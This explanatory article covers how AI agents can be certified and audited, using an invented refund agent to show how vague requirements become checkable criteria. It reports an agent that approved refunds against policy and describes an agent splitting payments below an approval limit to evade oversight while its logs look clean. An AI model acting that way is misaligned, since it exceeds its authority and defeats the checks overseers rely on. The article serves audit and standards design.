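# Auditable certification standards for AI agents

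## How certification works and what an AI agent is

In certification, an independent body checks a product, organisation or person against a written standard and issues a certificate if it finds that they meet the requirements. Such bodies certify radio transmitters, energy-saving appliances and factory workers' knowledge of food safety. Since 2025 certifiers have also offered certificates for AI agents, which are systems that plan, call software tools and take actions with limited human supervision. The value of such a certificate depends heavily on the standard, especially on whether an auditor can compare each requirement with evidence and reach a verdict.

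### An agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online retailer buys a customer-service agent from a software vendor. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the date against the retailer's refund policy and instructs the payment provider to return 60 euros to the customer's card. No employee sees the case before the refund is sent. The agent is built around a language model, which produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that other software carries out. A chatbot without tools could have written the same apology but could not have issued the refund.

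ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. Taken literally, this definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat agency as a matter of degree and use four dimensions from earlier work: how loosely people have specified the objective, how directly the system affects the world, how far it pursues goals and how far ahead it plans. A procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps ranks high on all four. A classifier that scores an application for a human decider ranks low, and they think an ordinary model audit is enough for it. The refund agent is close to the procurement agent, but it would be much closer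 to the classifier if it only recommended refunds and an employee issued them.

The definition of an agent has commercial consequences. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1, a standard written for agents, does not define the term, so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit for certification.

An auditor of the refund agent will check its payments before its text. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers passing the cost of such inventions on to businesses. But a chatbot's false promise costs the company nothing until a customer relies on it and an employee or a court honours it, whereas the refund agent pays the money itself. Digital Today relays an account from Suja Viswesan,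 a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. This is one executive's anecdote, so it shows that the failure happens but gives little indication of how often. In the same article, Noe Ramos, an executive at the software company Agiloft, says such failures last because autonomous systems often fail quietly, and small errors pile up before anyone notices.

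Actions also leave better evidence than replies do. A refund has an amount, a recipient and a time, and the payment provider keeps a record of it that the vendor does not write. If the policy sets a limit and a deadline, an auditor can check each refund against them. Deciding whether a reply was misleading takes judgement, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says logged fields cannot settle whether an agent followed rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. Zhao also separates an agent's configuration from the record of its runs. If the configuration lets an agent pay out 5,000 euros, only the run record shows whether it did.

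The lack of such evidence appears to be a problem for buyers. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders in which 74% had shut down or rolled back an agent for customer communications. Lack of auditability ranked third among the reasons, at 16%. The survey was commissioned by Sinch, a communications company that sells a product in this area.

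### From standard to certificate

The general name for this work is conformity assessment. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into steps. First, someone gathers evidence about the object by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then uses that evidence to decide whether the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement that it does. Further checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid over time, and accreditation gives outsiders a reason to trust whoever issued it. Several organisations usually share these steps.

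| Role | Task | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard writer | Sets the requirements | ISO and IEC, a trade association or a private company |
| Certified party | Puts controls in place and opens its records | The vendor |
| Auditor or test laboratory | Gathers evidence and compares it with the requirements | Reads refund records; tries to talk the agent into improper payments |
| Certification body | Reviews the evidence, decides, issues or withdraws the certificate | A firm independent of vendor and retailer |
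| Accreditation body | Checks that certifiers and laboratories are competent and impartial | The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, for example |
| Buyer | Relies on the certificate | The retailer |

Testing and certification are separate steps, though people often confuse them. In testing, a laboratory might try a thousand times to get an agent to issue a refund that the policy forbids, and succeed four times. The laboratory only reports that rate. The certification body then compares it with the limit in the standard and decides whether to certify the agent. Auditing is also different from testing, because an auditor collects records and statements of fact, such as last quarter's refund log, whereas a laboratory makes the agent do something new.

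One organisation can hold several roles. The table does not show the scheme owner, who sets the rules, including which tests count, who may carry them out and when a certificate lapses. In the ENERGY STAR programme for efficient appliances, the US Environmental Protection Agency runs the scheme and relies on independent certifiers to check the products.

Certification differs from weaker forms of assurance in who does the checking. ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard titled *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies an activity as first-party if the provider of the object performs it, second-party if someone with a user's interest does, and third-party if the performer is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Only a third-party statement is a certification. The retailer's own inspection of the agent is second-party work. A consultant whom the vendor hires and directs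 to run an internal audit is doing first-party work, even if the report carries the consultant's name. A third party can still be paid by the company it audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that this is the arrangement in most third-party audits of algorithms today.

Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body assesses certifiers and laboratories, never the agent, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited agent" has misused the word. The body's authority can come from a government, but ISO/IEC also allow it to come from contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owner, so a buyer who reads "accredited" on a certificate has to ask which source applies. The chain ends with accreditation bodies, which, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, though some also submit to assessment by their peers.

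### What exactly has the certifier checked?

Many certificates that software vendors hold are genuine but cover a management system rather than the agent. A management system is the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. The familiar standards are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart for AI. Bodies that certify management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. They check, within a defined scope, whether the vendor's documented policies and procedures meet the standard and whether its staff follow them.

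The retailer would learn from such a certificate that the refund vendor has, for instance, a procedure for assessing risks and a routine for handling complaints about its agents, but not how often the agent pays refunds that it should refuse. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), produced by a panel from universities, industry and civil society, warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. This mistake is serious for agents because a vendor can follow sound procedures and still ship an agent that customers can easily persuade to do things it shouldn't.

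Product certification, under ISO/IEC 17065, concerns the product itself, and the standard also covers services and processes. A product certificate for the refund agent would establish that a particular version, with particular tools and settings, met listed requirements when someone tested it. For example, the agent might have had to refuse refunds above its limit, or resist a customer who claimed to be the store manager. The certificate covers only the listed requirements. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but omits the heating element cannot provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety.

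Certifiers developed their product programmes largely for mass production, where a tested sample represents thousands of near-identical units. Installations of the refund agent are seldom identical, because each retailer supplies its own refund policy and connects its own database. The agent a retailer uses may therefore differ in important ways from the one tested in the laboratory. For this reason, the Certification Working Group wants certifiers to develop joint certificates that would cover both a specific product and the risk management around it.

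Accountants start from a claim, such as a vendor's statement that between January and June a supervisor approved every refund above 200 euros before payment. The accountant examines the evidence and signs a conclusion on whether the claim holds, measured against stated criteria. Accountants call this attestation. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for such engagements when they don't cover historical financial statements. Zhao writes that before accepting one, a practitioner asks whether the criteria are suitable and whether the evidence for a conclusion can be obtained. The attestation report that software buyers know best is SOC 2, which falls under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

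An attestation on the supervisor claim would give the retailer quite precise information about a past period, including more about actual refunds than a management-system certificate could provide. It would cover only the claims that the vendor chose to make. An ordinary SOC 2 report covers the vendor's general controls over its service and does not contain a claim like this one. Zeltser points out that it also doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material that the agent reads.

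The two professions use the word "attestation" differently, which causes some confusion. ISO/IEC counts any formal statement that an object fulfils its requirements as an attestation, including a certificate, and the 2020 edition lists claims among the possible objects, alongside products and systems. The distinction between certifying a product and attesting to a claim is therefore partly a matter of professional custom. For the retailer, the practical difference is whether the signature covers the vendor's organisation, a version of the agent, or a statement about what happened.

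### Documents that resemble a certificate

Vendors also show buyers documents that no independent body has signed, such as a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which the vendor itself states that its product meets a standard. The vendor may have good evidence, including tests by an outside laboratory, but it decides for itself whether the product conforms. Carnahan and Phelps associate declarations with cases where a failure would do little harm, where penalties deter suppliers from selling nonconforming products, or where such products can be removed from the market. A refund agent with a limit of 20 euros might qualify on the first ground, but one that can pay out thousands overnight seems a poor candidate.

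A benchmark score alone does not settle whether a system should pass. Zhao illustrates how little a score can support with a rerun of CatchBench, a benchmark from the same research group for methods that flag agents with more permissions than their task needs. One set of rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, where misses and false alarms both lower the score, but a rule that flags every agent scored 0.601. Across the six sources of test cases, the rule set's score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of declarations scored 1.000, so the result there reflected how the test data was built. These figures do not establish that the rules would work in a new deployment, and a retailer that had the score would still have to choose a pass mark.

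AI developers also run safety evaluations on their own models. However careful, these are first-party tests, and they usually cover only the language model. The refund agent combines a model with a payment tool, a spending limit, an approval step and a retailer's policy, and the model's developer may never have seen that combination. Public documentation has the same gap. Zhao observes that NIST's 2026 draft templates cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work. If the refund vendor tests the assembled agent, the test covers the right system, but the retailer still has to trust the vendor's account of the result.

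A vendor may also say that it "follows" a published framework. The Certification Working Group complains that people already misuse guidance such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as a basis for conformity assessment, although most such guidance has a different purpose and its "requirements" may be much less thorough than those of a standard written for auditors.

### Two auditors and one agent

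A third-party signature removes one reason for doubt, the vendor's interest in the outcome, but another certifier might not have signed. Carnahan and Phelps ask that standards for conformity assessment be precise and contain requirements for objective verification. To see why this matters, suppose the refund agent must meet the requirement "a person approves large refunds". One auditor adopts the vendor's definition of large, 500 euros, samples forty such refunds from the vendor's log, finds a recorded click beside each and passes the agent. An equally skilled auditor treats three refunds of 190 euros to one customer in one afternoon as a single large refund, asks the payment provider for its records, finds no approval and reports a nonconformity.

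Neither auditor has made a mistake, because the requirement didn't define what counts as large, whose records to use or what an approval consists of, and each auditor had to decide. The retailer sees only whether the agent was certified, so it can't tell which interpretation led to that result. When will two competent auditors reach the same verdict on the same agent under the same standard?

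## What a requirement must state before anyone can audit it

The two auditors of the refund agent disagreed because "a person approves large refunds" left them to define its terms. Competent auditors will usually reach the same verdict only if the requirement defines those terms. Accountants and standards bodies have written down what this involves, but people who audit AI systems have made little use of their work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents it covered referred to an established standard or certification. Evaluation criteria varied significantly as a result.

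### What makes criteria suitable

Accountants use the word "criteria" for the benchmarks they measure something against. When an accountant audits an agent against a standard, the criteria are the standard's requirements. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for this work. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) lists five characteristics of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability.

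Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who use them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results. "Large refunds" fails this test because the two auditors read it differently. Relevant criteria help the people who will use the result make a decision. Complete criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change that decision, so a refund requirement that ignores vouchers may be incomplete for a retailer whose agent issues many of them. Neutral criteria give the retailer an unbiased result, and they wouldn't be neutral if the vendor defined "large" as just above the biggest refund its agent had ever paid. Finally, the users must be able to understand the result.

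The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. If nobody can fix the criteria, the accountant must normally decline the job. An accountant who discovers the problem after accepting the job must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if they stay. Criteria set by law, or by recognised expert bodies with a transparent process, are presumed suitable, but this presumption can be rebutted, for example when a legal duty is too vague to audit. A standard that a company develops for sale gets no such presumption, so the accountant may have more to check.

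ISO/IEC 17007 gives guidance for people who write requirements. In the first edition, ISO/IEC (2009) ask for enough detail to make results comparable and reproducible, whether the supplier, the buyer or an independent body does the checking. They recommend that writers state a requirement as a result or outcome, add limiting values and tolerances where these matter, and name the method for determining whether the object meets it. A reference to another document should include that document's date, because its contents can change. The retailer's refund policy, for example, needs a version number for this reason.

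ISO and IEC's examples are less precise than they advise. One requires a security management system to make the environment secure and keep improving, but sets no limiting value. ISO/IEC (2026) replaced this edition in February and kept comparability of results as one of five principles. In the draft of the new edition, ISO/IEC (2024) define a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, and note that it can be detailed or general. So a sentence can meet this definition and still be too vague for two auditors to agree on.

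### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao applies the accountants' approach to single claims about agents. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy the agent must follow, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor can obtain and whose writers the claim names;
- the decision rule.

An auditor can't test the claim "Our agent is safe" because it doesn't specify a policy, the actions and period covered, or the records that would support it. The policy corresponds to the accountant's criteria, the actions and period to the subject matter, and the records to the evidence. Zhao also asks for the name of whoever wrote the records, because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Laws can lack these elements too. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems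 allow automatic logging, but doesn't specify which logs would settle a particular claim. Zhao also wants the auditor and the operator to agree on the decision rule before anyone examines the records, since an auditor who sets the pass mark afterwards could set it to get a particular result.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the missing item must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if every action conforms and there is evidence that the records captured them all. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the record that would have settled it.

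An auditor who never uses the third verdict will sometimes have to guess. Suppose the agent paid a refund of 300 euros one afternoon in March, and the retailer has lost the approval log for that afternoon. A supervisor may or may not have approved the payment, and the surviving records are the same either way. Any rule that works from the records alone must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them. Zhao proves this in general under a formal model of who writes which records.

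Forcing a choice would also create bad incentives. If auditors treated a missing log as a pass, a vendor with something to hide would benefit from losing the log. If they treated it as a violation, a failed hard disk would lead them to find that the agent overpaid customers. Zhao proposes reporting the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict on the claim. Similarly, the IAASB requires an accountant to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw if they can't obtain enough assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be sufficient.

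A certifier has fewer options, because it must either issue the certificate or withhold it. ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. Under that definition, the certifier has no grounds to issue a certificate when a claim is undecidable, even though it has not shown that the vendor did anything wrong.

### The refund requirement, step by step

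The following example uses an invented policy and figures. It starts from a sentence that a vendor might well put on its website: "The agent does not issue unauthorised refunds."

The requirement must first state what is being audited, here version 3.2 of the whole refund agent as the retailer runs it, including the approval step. Under this definition, if the model requests an improper refund and the approval step blocks it, the agent has issued nothing. Two auditors could still disagree about whether a payment that the provider later reversed was "issued", and about almost every aspect of what "unauthorised" means.

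The requirement must also state the prohibited action. In this case, the agent must not cause the payment provider to pay a customer money in breach of refund policy version 7. This wording covers a payment that is later reversed, because the provider did pay it, but not a voucher. Because it names the version, a payment that breached the policy in April is still a breach if the policy changes in May. But if version 7 states only that large refunds need approval, without defining "large", the old dispute over what is prohibited remains.

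The requirement must therefore state its conditions. Each payment must match an order in the retailer's database, must not exceed the price of that order and must be made within 30 days after delivery. If a payment brings the total refunded to one card within 24 hours above 200 euros, an employee must first approve it, naming the order and the amount. The requirement applies to payments made from 1 January to 30 June 2026. Under these conditions both auditors would treat the three refunds of 190 euros alike, provided they went to one card, because the second and third needed approval. The auditors could still disagree about whether the agent passes, even if they agreed on every payment, because one might fail it for the first bad payment and the other might accept eight.

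To resolve this, the standard must specify a measure, such as the improper share of payments or of money. If an agent pays a thousand correct refunds of 10 euros and one improper refund of 5,000 euros, the improper refund is about 0.1% of the payments but a third of the money. If the standard counts payments, auditors will all calculate the same figure, but a retailer that fears one large loss more than many small ones might reasonably call the measure incomplete and ask for a second limit, on the amount.

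The requirement must also state a threshold. The original sentence implies zero, which is simple to apply, but the vendor could then lose its certificate over one mistyped delivery date among thousands of refunds. The example allows one improper payment per thousand. An auditor has no special expertise in choosing this number, because it depends on how much loss the retailer will accept.

An audit's result can depend heavily on the measure and the threshold, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows. To assess the risk that a model leaks personal data, it measures the share of trials in which email addresses from the model's input reappear in its output. It uses published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which disclosed the data in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% with one example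 and 84% with three. The taxonomy's thresholds convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity determines the grade, an E. Averaging the rates would have given 45% and obscured how sharply disclosure rose with only a few examples. The taxonomy describes its thresholds as a first attempt, and Eticas does not publish those for most other risks. The IAASB requires that intended users have access to the criteria, so a buyer should ask to see the thresholds before relying on such a grade.

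Even with the threshold set, the auditors of the refund agent could use different records. One might read the vendor's log, which lists 19,400 payments, while the other reads the payment provider's, which lists 20,000. The standard should therefore specify the records to use: the payment provider's export of all refunds in the period, the retailer's order database for prices and delivery dates, and the log of the retailer's approval system, which the agent cannot write to. It should also specify whether the auditor checks every payment or a sample.

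The auditors can now disagree only about what to do when a record is missing, and the decision rule must cover that. Zhao's verdicts concern claims about every action, which a single proven breach contradicts. When a claim tolerates some breaches, the auditor has to consider the best and worst cases for the unresolved records. The limit here is 20 improper payments out of 20,000. If the auditor proves 12 breaches and cannot resolve 5 other payments, the claim is supported, because there are at most 17 breaches. If there are 12 proven breaches and 30 unresolved payments, the total could be anywhere from 12 to 42, so the claim is undecidable. If the auditor proves 25 breaches, the claim is contradicted whatever the missing records contained.

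The whole requirement now reads:

> This requirement covers every refund that the payment provider makes from 1 January to 30 June 2026 on the instruction of refund agent version 3.2, as installed at the retailer. At most one in 1,000 of these refunds may breach refund policy version 7. A refund breaches the policy if it matches no order, exceeds the order price, or is made more than 30 days after delivery. It also breaches the policy if it brings the total refunded to one card in 24 hours above 200 euros, unless an employee approved that order and amount beforehand. The auditor checks every refund in the provider's export against the order database and the approval system's log. The claim that the agent met the requirement is contradicted if proven breaches exceed the limit. It is supported if the export is complete and proven breaches, plus refunds the auditor could not resolve, stay within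 the limit. Otherwise, it is undecidable.

Even this would leave some disputes unresolved. A customer with two cards can still collect 380 euros without approval, and no log shows whether the employee who approved a refund had read the request. The requirement is also much narrower than the sentence on the vendor's website, and a vendor can design an agent to meet only its exact wording. The IAASB lets an accountant report on one aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, but the report may then need to make clear that it doesn't cover the rest. A certificate based on this requirement should likewise quote it in full, because a retailer would take "does not issue unauthorised refunds" to cover more than anyone had checked.

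### Outcomes, controls and documents

The finished requirement is about an outcome, the number of improper refunds customers received. A standard can also address the same risk by requiring a control or a document, but compliance would then prove something different.

| Type | Example for the refund agent | What meeting it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At most one in 1,000 refunds from January to June breached the policy | How the agent performed in that period | Why it did so, and whether it will continue |
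| Control | The payment service rejects refunds above the limit that lack a recorded approval | That the barrier existed and, if the auditor tested it over the period, that it worked | Losses that the barrier does not address, such as refunds for goods that never shipped |
| Document | The vendor has a written procedure for approving refunds and reviews it every year | That the vendor wrote and reviewed the procedure | Whether anyone follows it, and whether the agent can bypass it |

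ISO/IEC favour performance requirements over design requirements, partly because performance requirements leave developers free to improve the technology. For agents, though, they have two weaknesses. A new agent that handles refunds has no record to examine, and an agent with a clean six-month record may only have been lucky, if no customer tried to cheat it in that time.

Controls give a reason to expect the same result next month, but an auditor has to check several things about each one. For the controls a company uses to prepare the information under audit, the IAASB distinguishes sound design, implementation and effective operation, and it does not accept the staff's word as proof of implementation. The refund limit could fail in any of these three ways. A limit on single payments is badly designed if customers can split a claim into three smaller ones. A well-designed limit has no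 effect if the retailer never switched it on, and even if the retailer did, it may have been off for a week in April during an update.

Documents are the weakest evidence of how the agent behaves, but an audit needs them. If the retailer had never written refund policy version 7, neither auditor could have called a refund improper. The problem arises when a standard accepts a document as proof that a control works. For the refund agent, requirements on both the outcome and the payment service would probably be more useful than either alone, because auditors could confirm from the outcome that the limit held and see from the payment service's control why it should hold again.

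### Measuring agreement between auditors

Whoever writes a standard can test how precise a requirement is by giving the same evidence to two auditors, who work separately, and comparing their verdicts. Counting the matches would be misleading, because two auditors who pass most items will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

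Suppose two auditors judge the same 100 refunds. Each passes 70, and they give the same verdict on 80. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a refund with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so these auditors achieved roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

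Researchers often describe kappa values with a scale by Landis and Koch. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods of governing AI systems while they run, uses it to call 0.53 "moderate" and 0.74 "substantial". These labels seem generous for certification. With a kappa of 0.52, the two auditors disagreed on one refund in five, and a vendor would have good reason to choose the more lenient auditor.

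Low agreement can result from poor evidence as well as from poor wording. *CUAAudit* (2026), a study of AI models as auditors of agents that operate a computer, lists success that is hard to infer, several plausible interpretations and different implicit assumptions as possible causes. The auditors may also lack competence, but some evidence suggests that the criterion itself makes a large difference. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three judges scored the same test runs for several kinds of bad behaviour and for how realistic the scenario was. Their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle three judges), ranged from 0.63 for harmful compliance to 0.75 for sycophancy, but only from −0.04 to 0.15 for realism. Alpha also falls when all the scenarios are about equally realistic, so the wording of the criterion may not explain the whole gap.

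*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) gives a better idea of what a standard writer could fix. Two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were at most one level apart in 96.7%. They disagreed mostly where documentation described a control but the files contained no inspectable evidence that it was enforced. For example, the documentation might describe a vulnerability scan when no automatic check blocked the release of unscanned software. The assessors gave ambiguous cases the lower score. The study did not test its conclusion that more inspectable evidence would improve agreement. For the refund agent, a standard could similarly ask for the payment service's log of rejected refunds instead of the manual that describes the limit.

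That study also reports two weighted kappas, 0.58 and 0.73, which penalise small disagreements less than large ones. Weighting makes sense for a study of risk scores, but a certifier should care more about the 40% of cases where the scores differed, since a difference of one level can decide whether the agent passes.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everything passes, as one would hope for a certified agent. If two auditors each pass 95 of 100 refunds and agree on 92, the agreement expected by chance is 0.905 and kappa is only about 0.16. *SpecEval* (2025), which had people judge whether AI models' responses complied with written rules of behaviour, found seemingly low kappas and attributed them to the high share of compliant responses. A standard writer can reduce this effect by including plenty of improper refunds in the test set. Kappa is also unstable when the test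 set is small. *Beyond Training* had only seven items, and a single changed rating would have moved its weighted kappa by about 0.13, so it also reports raw agreement.

Auditors can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Arya Forge* (2026), two AI reviewers built on the same model checked 200 records of financial training data and agreed on numeric correctness in 80% of cases, with a kappa of 0.573. *Arya Forge* warns that agreement is not accuracy. Two copies of one model may well share blind spots, and so may two auditors from the same firm. Auditors also agree easily when a requirement is trivial. Two auditors would nearly always agree on whether the vendor has a written refund procedure, but the retailer would learn very little from the answer.

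To measure an auditor's accuracy, someone has to know the right answers in advance. Zhao outlines a test for this but has not yet run it. The organisers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete some of the records, and count how often the auditor reaches the correct verdict, which may be "undecidable".

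## Turning vague safety commitments into checkable criteria

Refunds were a fairly easy case because payments leave records and the retailer's policy already specified an amount and a deadline. Vendors also make broader promises about an agent's behaviour, such as that it prevents harmful outputs, works under appropriate human oversight, is robust to attack or acts within its authorised scope. Someone writing a standard can make part of each promise checkable, but some of its meaning is always lost.

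### "Prevents harmful outputs"

Suppose the refund agent politely tells a customer that she can't return a faulty kettle, although the law gives her that right. A consumer lawyer would call this reply harmful, but a tester who looks for insults and instructions for making weapons would not. More evidence won't help, because they have read the same reply and disagree about what "harmful" means. Whoever writes the standard has to replace the word with a list of specific prohibitions, such as disclosing another customer's address or misstating a customer's right to return goods.

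A program can search the agent's replies for addresses. It would probably miss "the lady across the road with the twins got her money back last week", which contains no name or address but may well identify someone. Logs alone can't show whether the agent followed this kind of rule, because somebody has to interpret the words. A standard can make interpretation more consistent by requiring a written guide with examples, two reviewers who work separately and a procedure for settling disagreements. The certificate then establishes that reviewers using this guide found no more than a stated number of violations, which is a weaker claim than the vendor's.

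"Prevents" also implies that the agent never fails, which no finite test can prove. An agent that gives a harmful reply in one conversation out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent test conversations without giving one (0.999^1,000). At a million conversations a year, it would give about 1,000 harmful replies. The standard writer can set a maximum failure rate instead, but for some items it is better to require a control that makes the failure impossible. An agent without access to other customers' addresses can't look them up and disclose them. But such controls exist only for harms that someone has already identified, while the original promise covered all harms.

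### "Appropriate human oversight"

The usual mistake in assessing oversight is to accept documents in place of behaviour. The vendor shows the auditor a training certificate, a screenshot of the approval page and a policy that names a supervisor. These prove only that the vendor planned for oversight. A standard can also specify which actions need approval, what the approver must see beforehand, and how quickly a supervisor must be able to stop the agent, which the auditor can time.

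Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The firm's agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no permission on record for that email. The firm's own policy requires one, so if the server's records are complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. Zhao had to narrow the claim considerably to make it checkable, leaving out emails without attachments and letting a person approve a whole batch at once.

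The records still can't show what the approver understood. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence of either. Requiring supervisors to confirm more actions may even make them less likely to read each one. If a standard set a minimum reading time, supervisors could meet it by leaving the page open. A better test would probably be to plant improper refund requests among the real ones and count how many the supervisor rejects, although supervisors who know about the test may be more careful while it lasts.

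*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful outcomes, could produce agents that evade oversight. A refund agent might learn to split payments so that each stays below the approval limit. Its approval log would then look perfect, because every payment that needed approval had received it.

### "Robust to attack"

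No agent is robust to every attack, so a robustness requirement has to specify the attacks, the number of attempts, what the attacker knows and what counts as success. For example, a hypothetical standard might require that testers obtain at most two improper refunds in 500 attempts using ten listed prompt injection methods. The test would not cover other methods, and real attackers can read the list and choose a method it omits.

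Many thresholds have no stated basis. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, whose grading of personal-data leaks appeared earlier, are unusually open about theirs. They assign their worst severity from a 60% leak rate when the data came from the conversation, but from 30% when the model memorised it in training. They justify the stricter limit by arguing that a user who enters data has some awareness of the exposure, which is lacking when a model reproduces training data. This explains why the limit for memorised data is lower, but not why they chose 30 and 60 over, say, 10 and 20. They also say that in regulated settings a single leak may deserve a high severity whatever the rate.

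A retailer can derive a threshold from the loss it will accept. Suppose it expects 1,000 attempted frauds a year, each worth up to 200 euros, and can bear a loss of 5,000 euros. If every attempt succeeded, the frauds could cost 200,000 euros, so at most 2.5% may succeed. The estimate of 1,000 attempts may be wrong, but the retailer can correct it after a year and recalculate the threshold, which it couldn't do if the threshold were arbitrary.

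### "Acts within its authorised scope"

This promise looks like the easiest to check, because a vendor can list what the agent may do. Nannini and colleagues say the provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also discuss limiting the agent's permissions outside the language model. With such limits, the refund agent's payment service would reject a forbidden payment whatever text the model produced. An auditor can compare the inventory with the agent's settings and actions.

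However, the vendor usually writes the scope. In Zhao's email case, the agent's settings let it write to any address, although its task involves only one outside lawyer, so an email to a newspaper is within scope. A vendor could meet the criterion but defeat its purpose by authorising everything. The standard writer can forbid permissions that the agent's task doesn't need, but then someone must judge what the task needs. Even within a sensible scope, an agent can do damage. If the refund agent may refund any order up to 200 euros, it could refund every small order in the shop.

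### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, specifies how to measure bias in automated tools for selecting staff, but not how much bias is acceptable. Employers that use certain tools of this kind must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects members of different groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate further, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can still comply however low its published ratio is.

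The law is much less precise about which tools it covers. It covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and have different legal duties, and an applicant can't see how either employer weighs the output.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what outsiders could learn. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After the researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

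The researchers don't conclude that violations are widespread, although these figures suggest it, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may be waiting for an auditor or may be breaking the law. They call this uncertainty "null compliance", and it closely resembles Zhao's undecidable verdict. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers also note that their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and that students who didn't apply for jobs couldn't see notices sent only to applicants.

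Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The researchers say their data is consistent with selective publication but can't prove it. Employers do have an incentive to withhold low ratios. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could be used against the employer in a discrimination case that costs far more.

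*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 published audits they could find up to early November 2024 and reported extensive difficulty identifying them.

The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Vague wording was probably only part of the reason for the gap, because the department had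 not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

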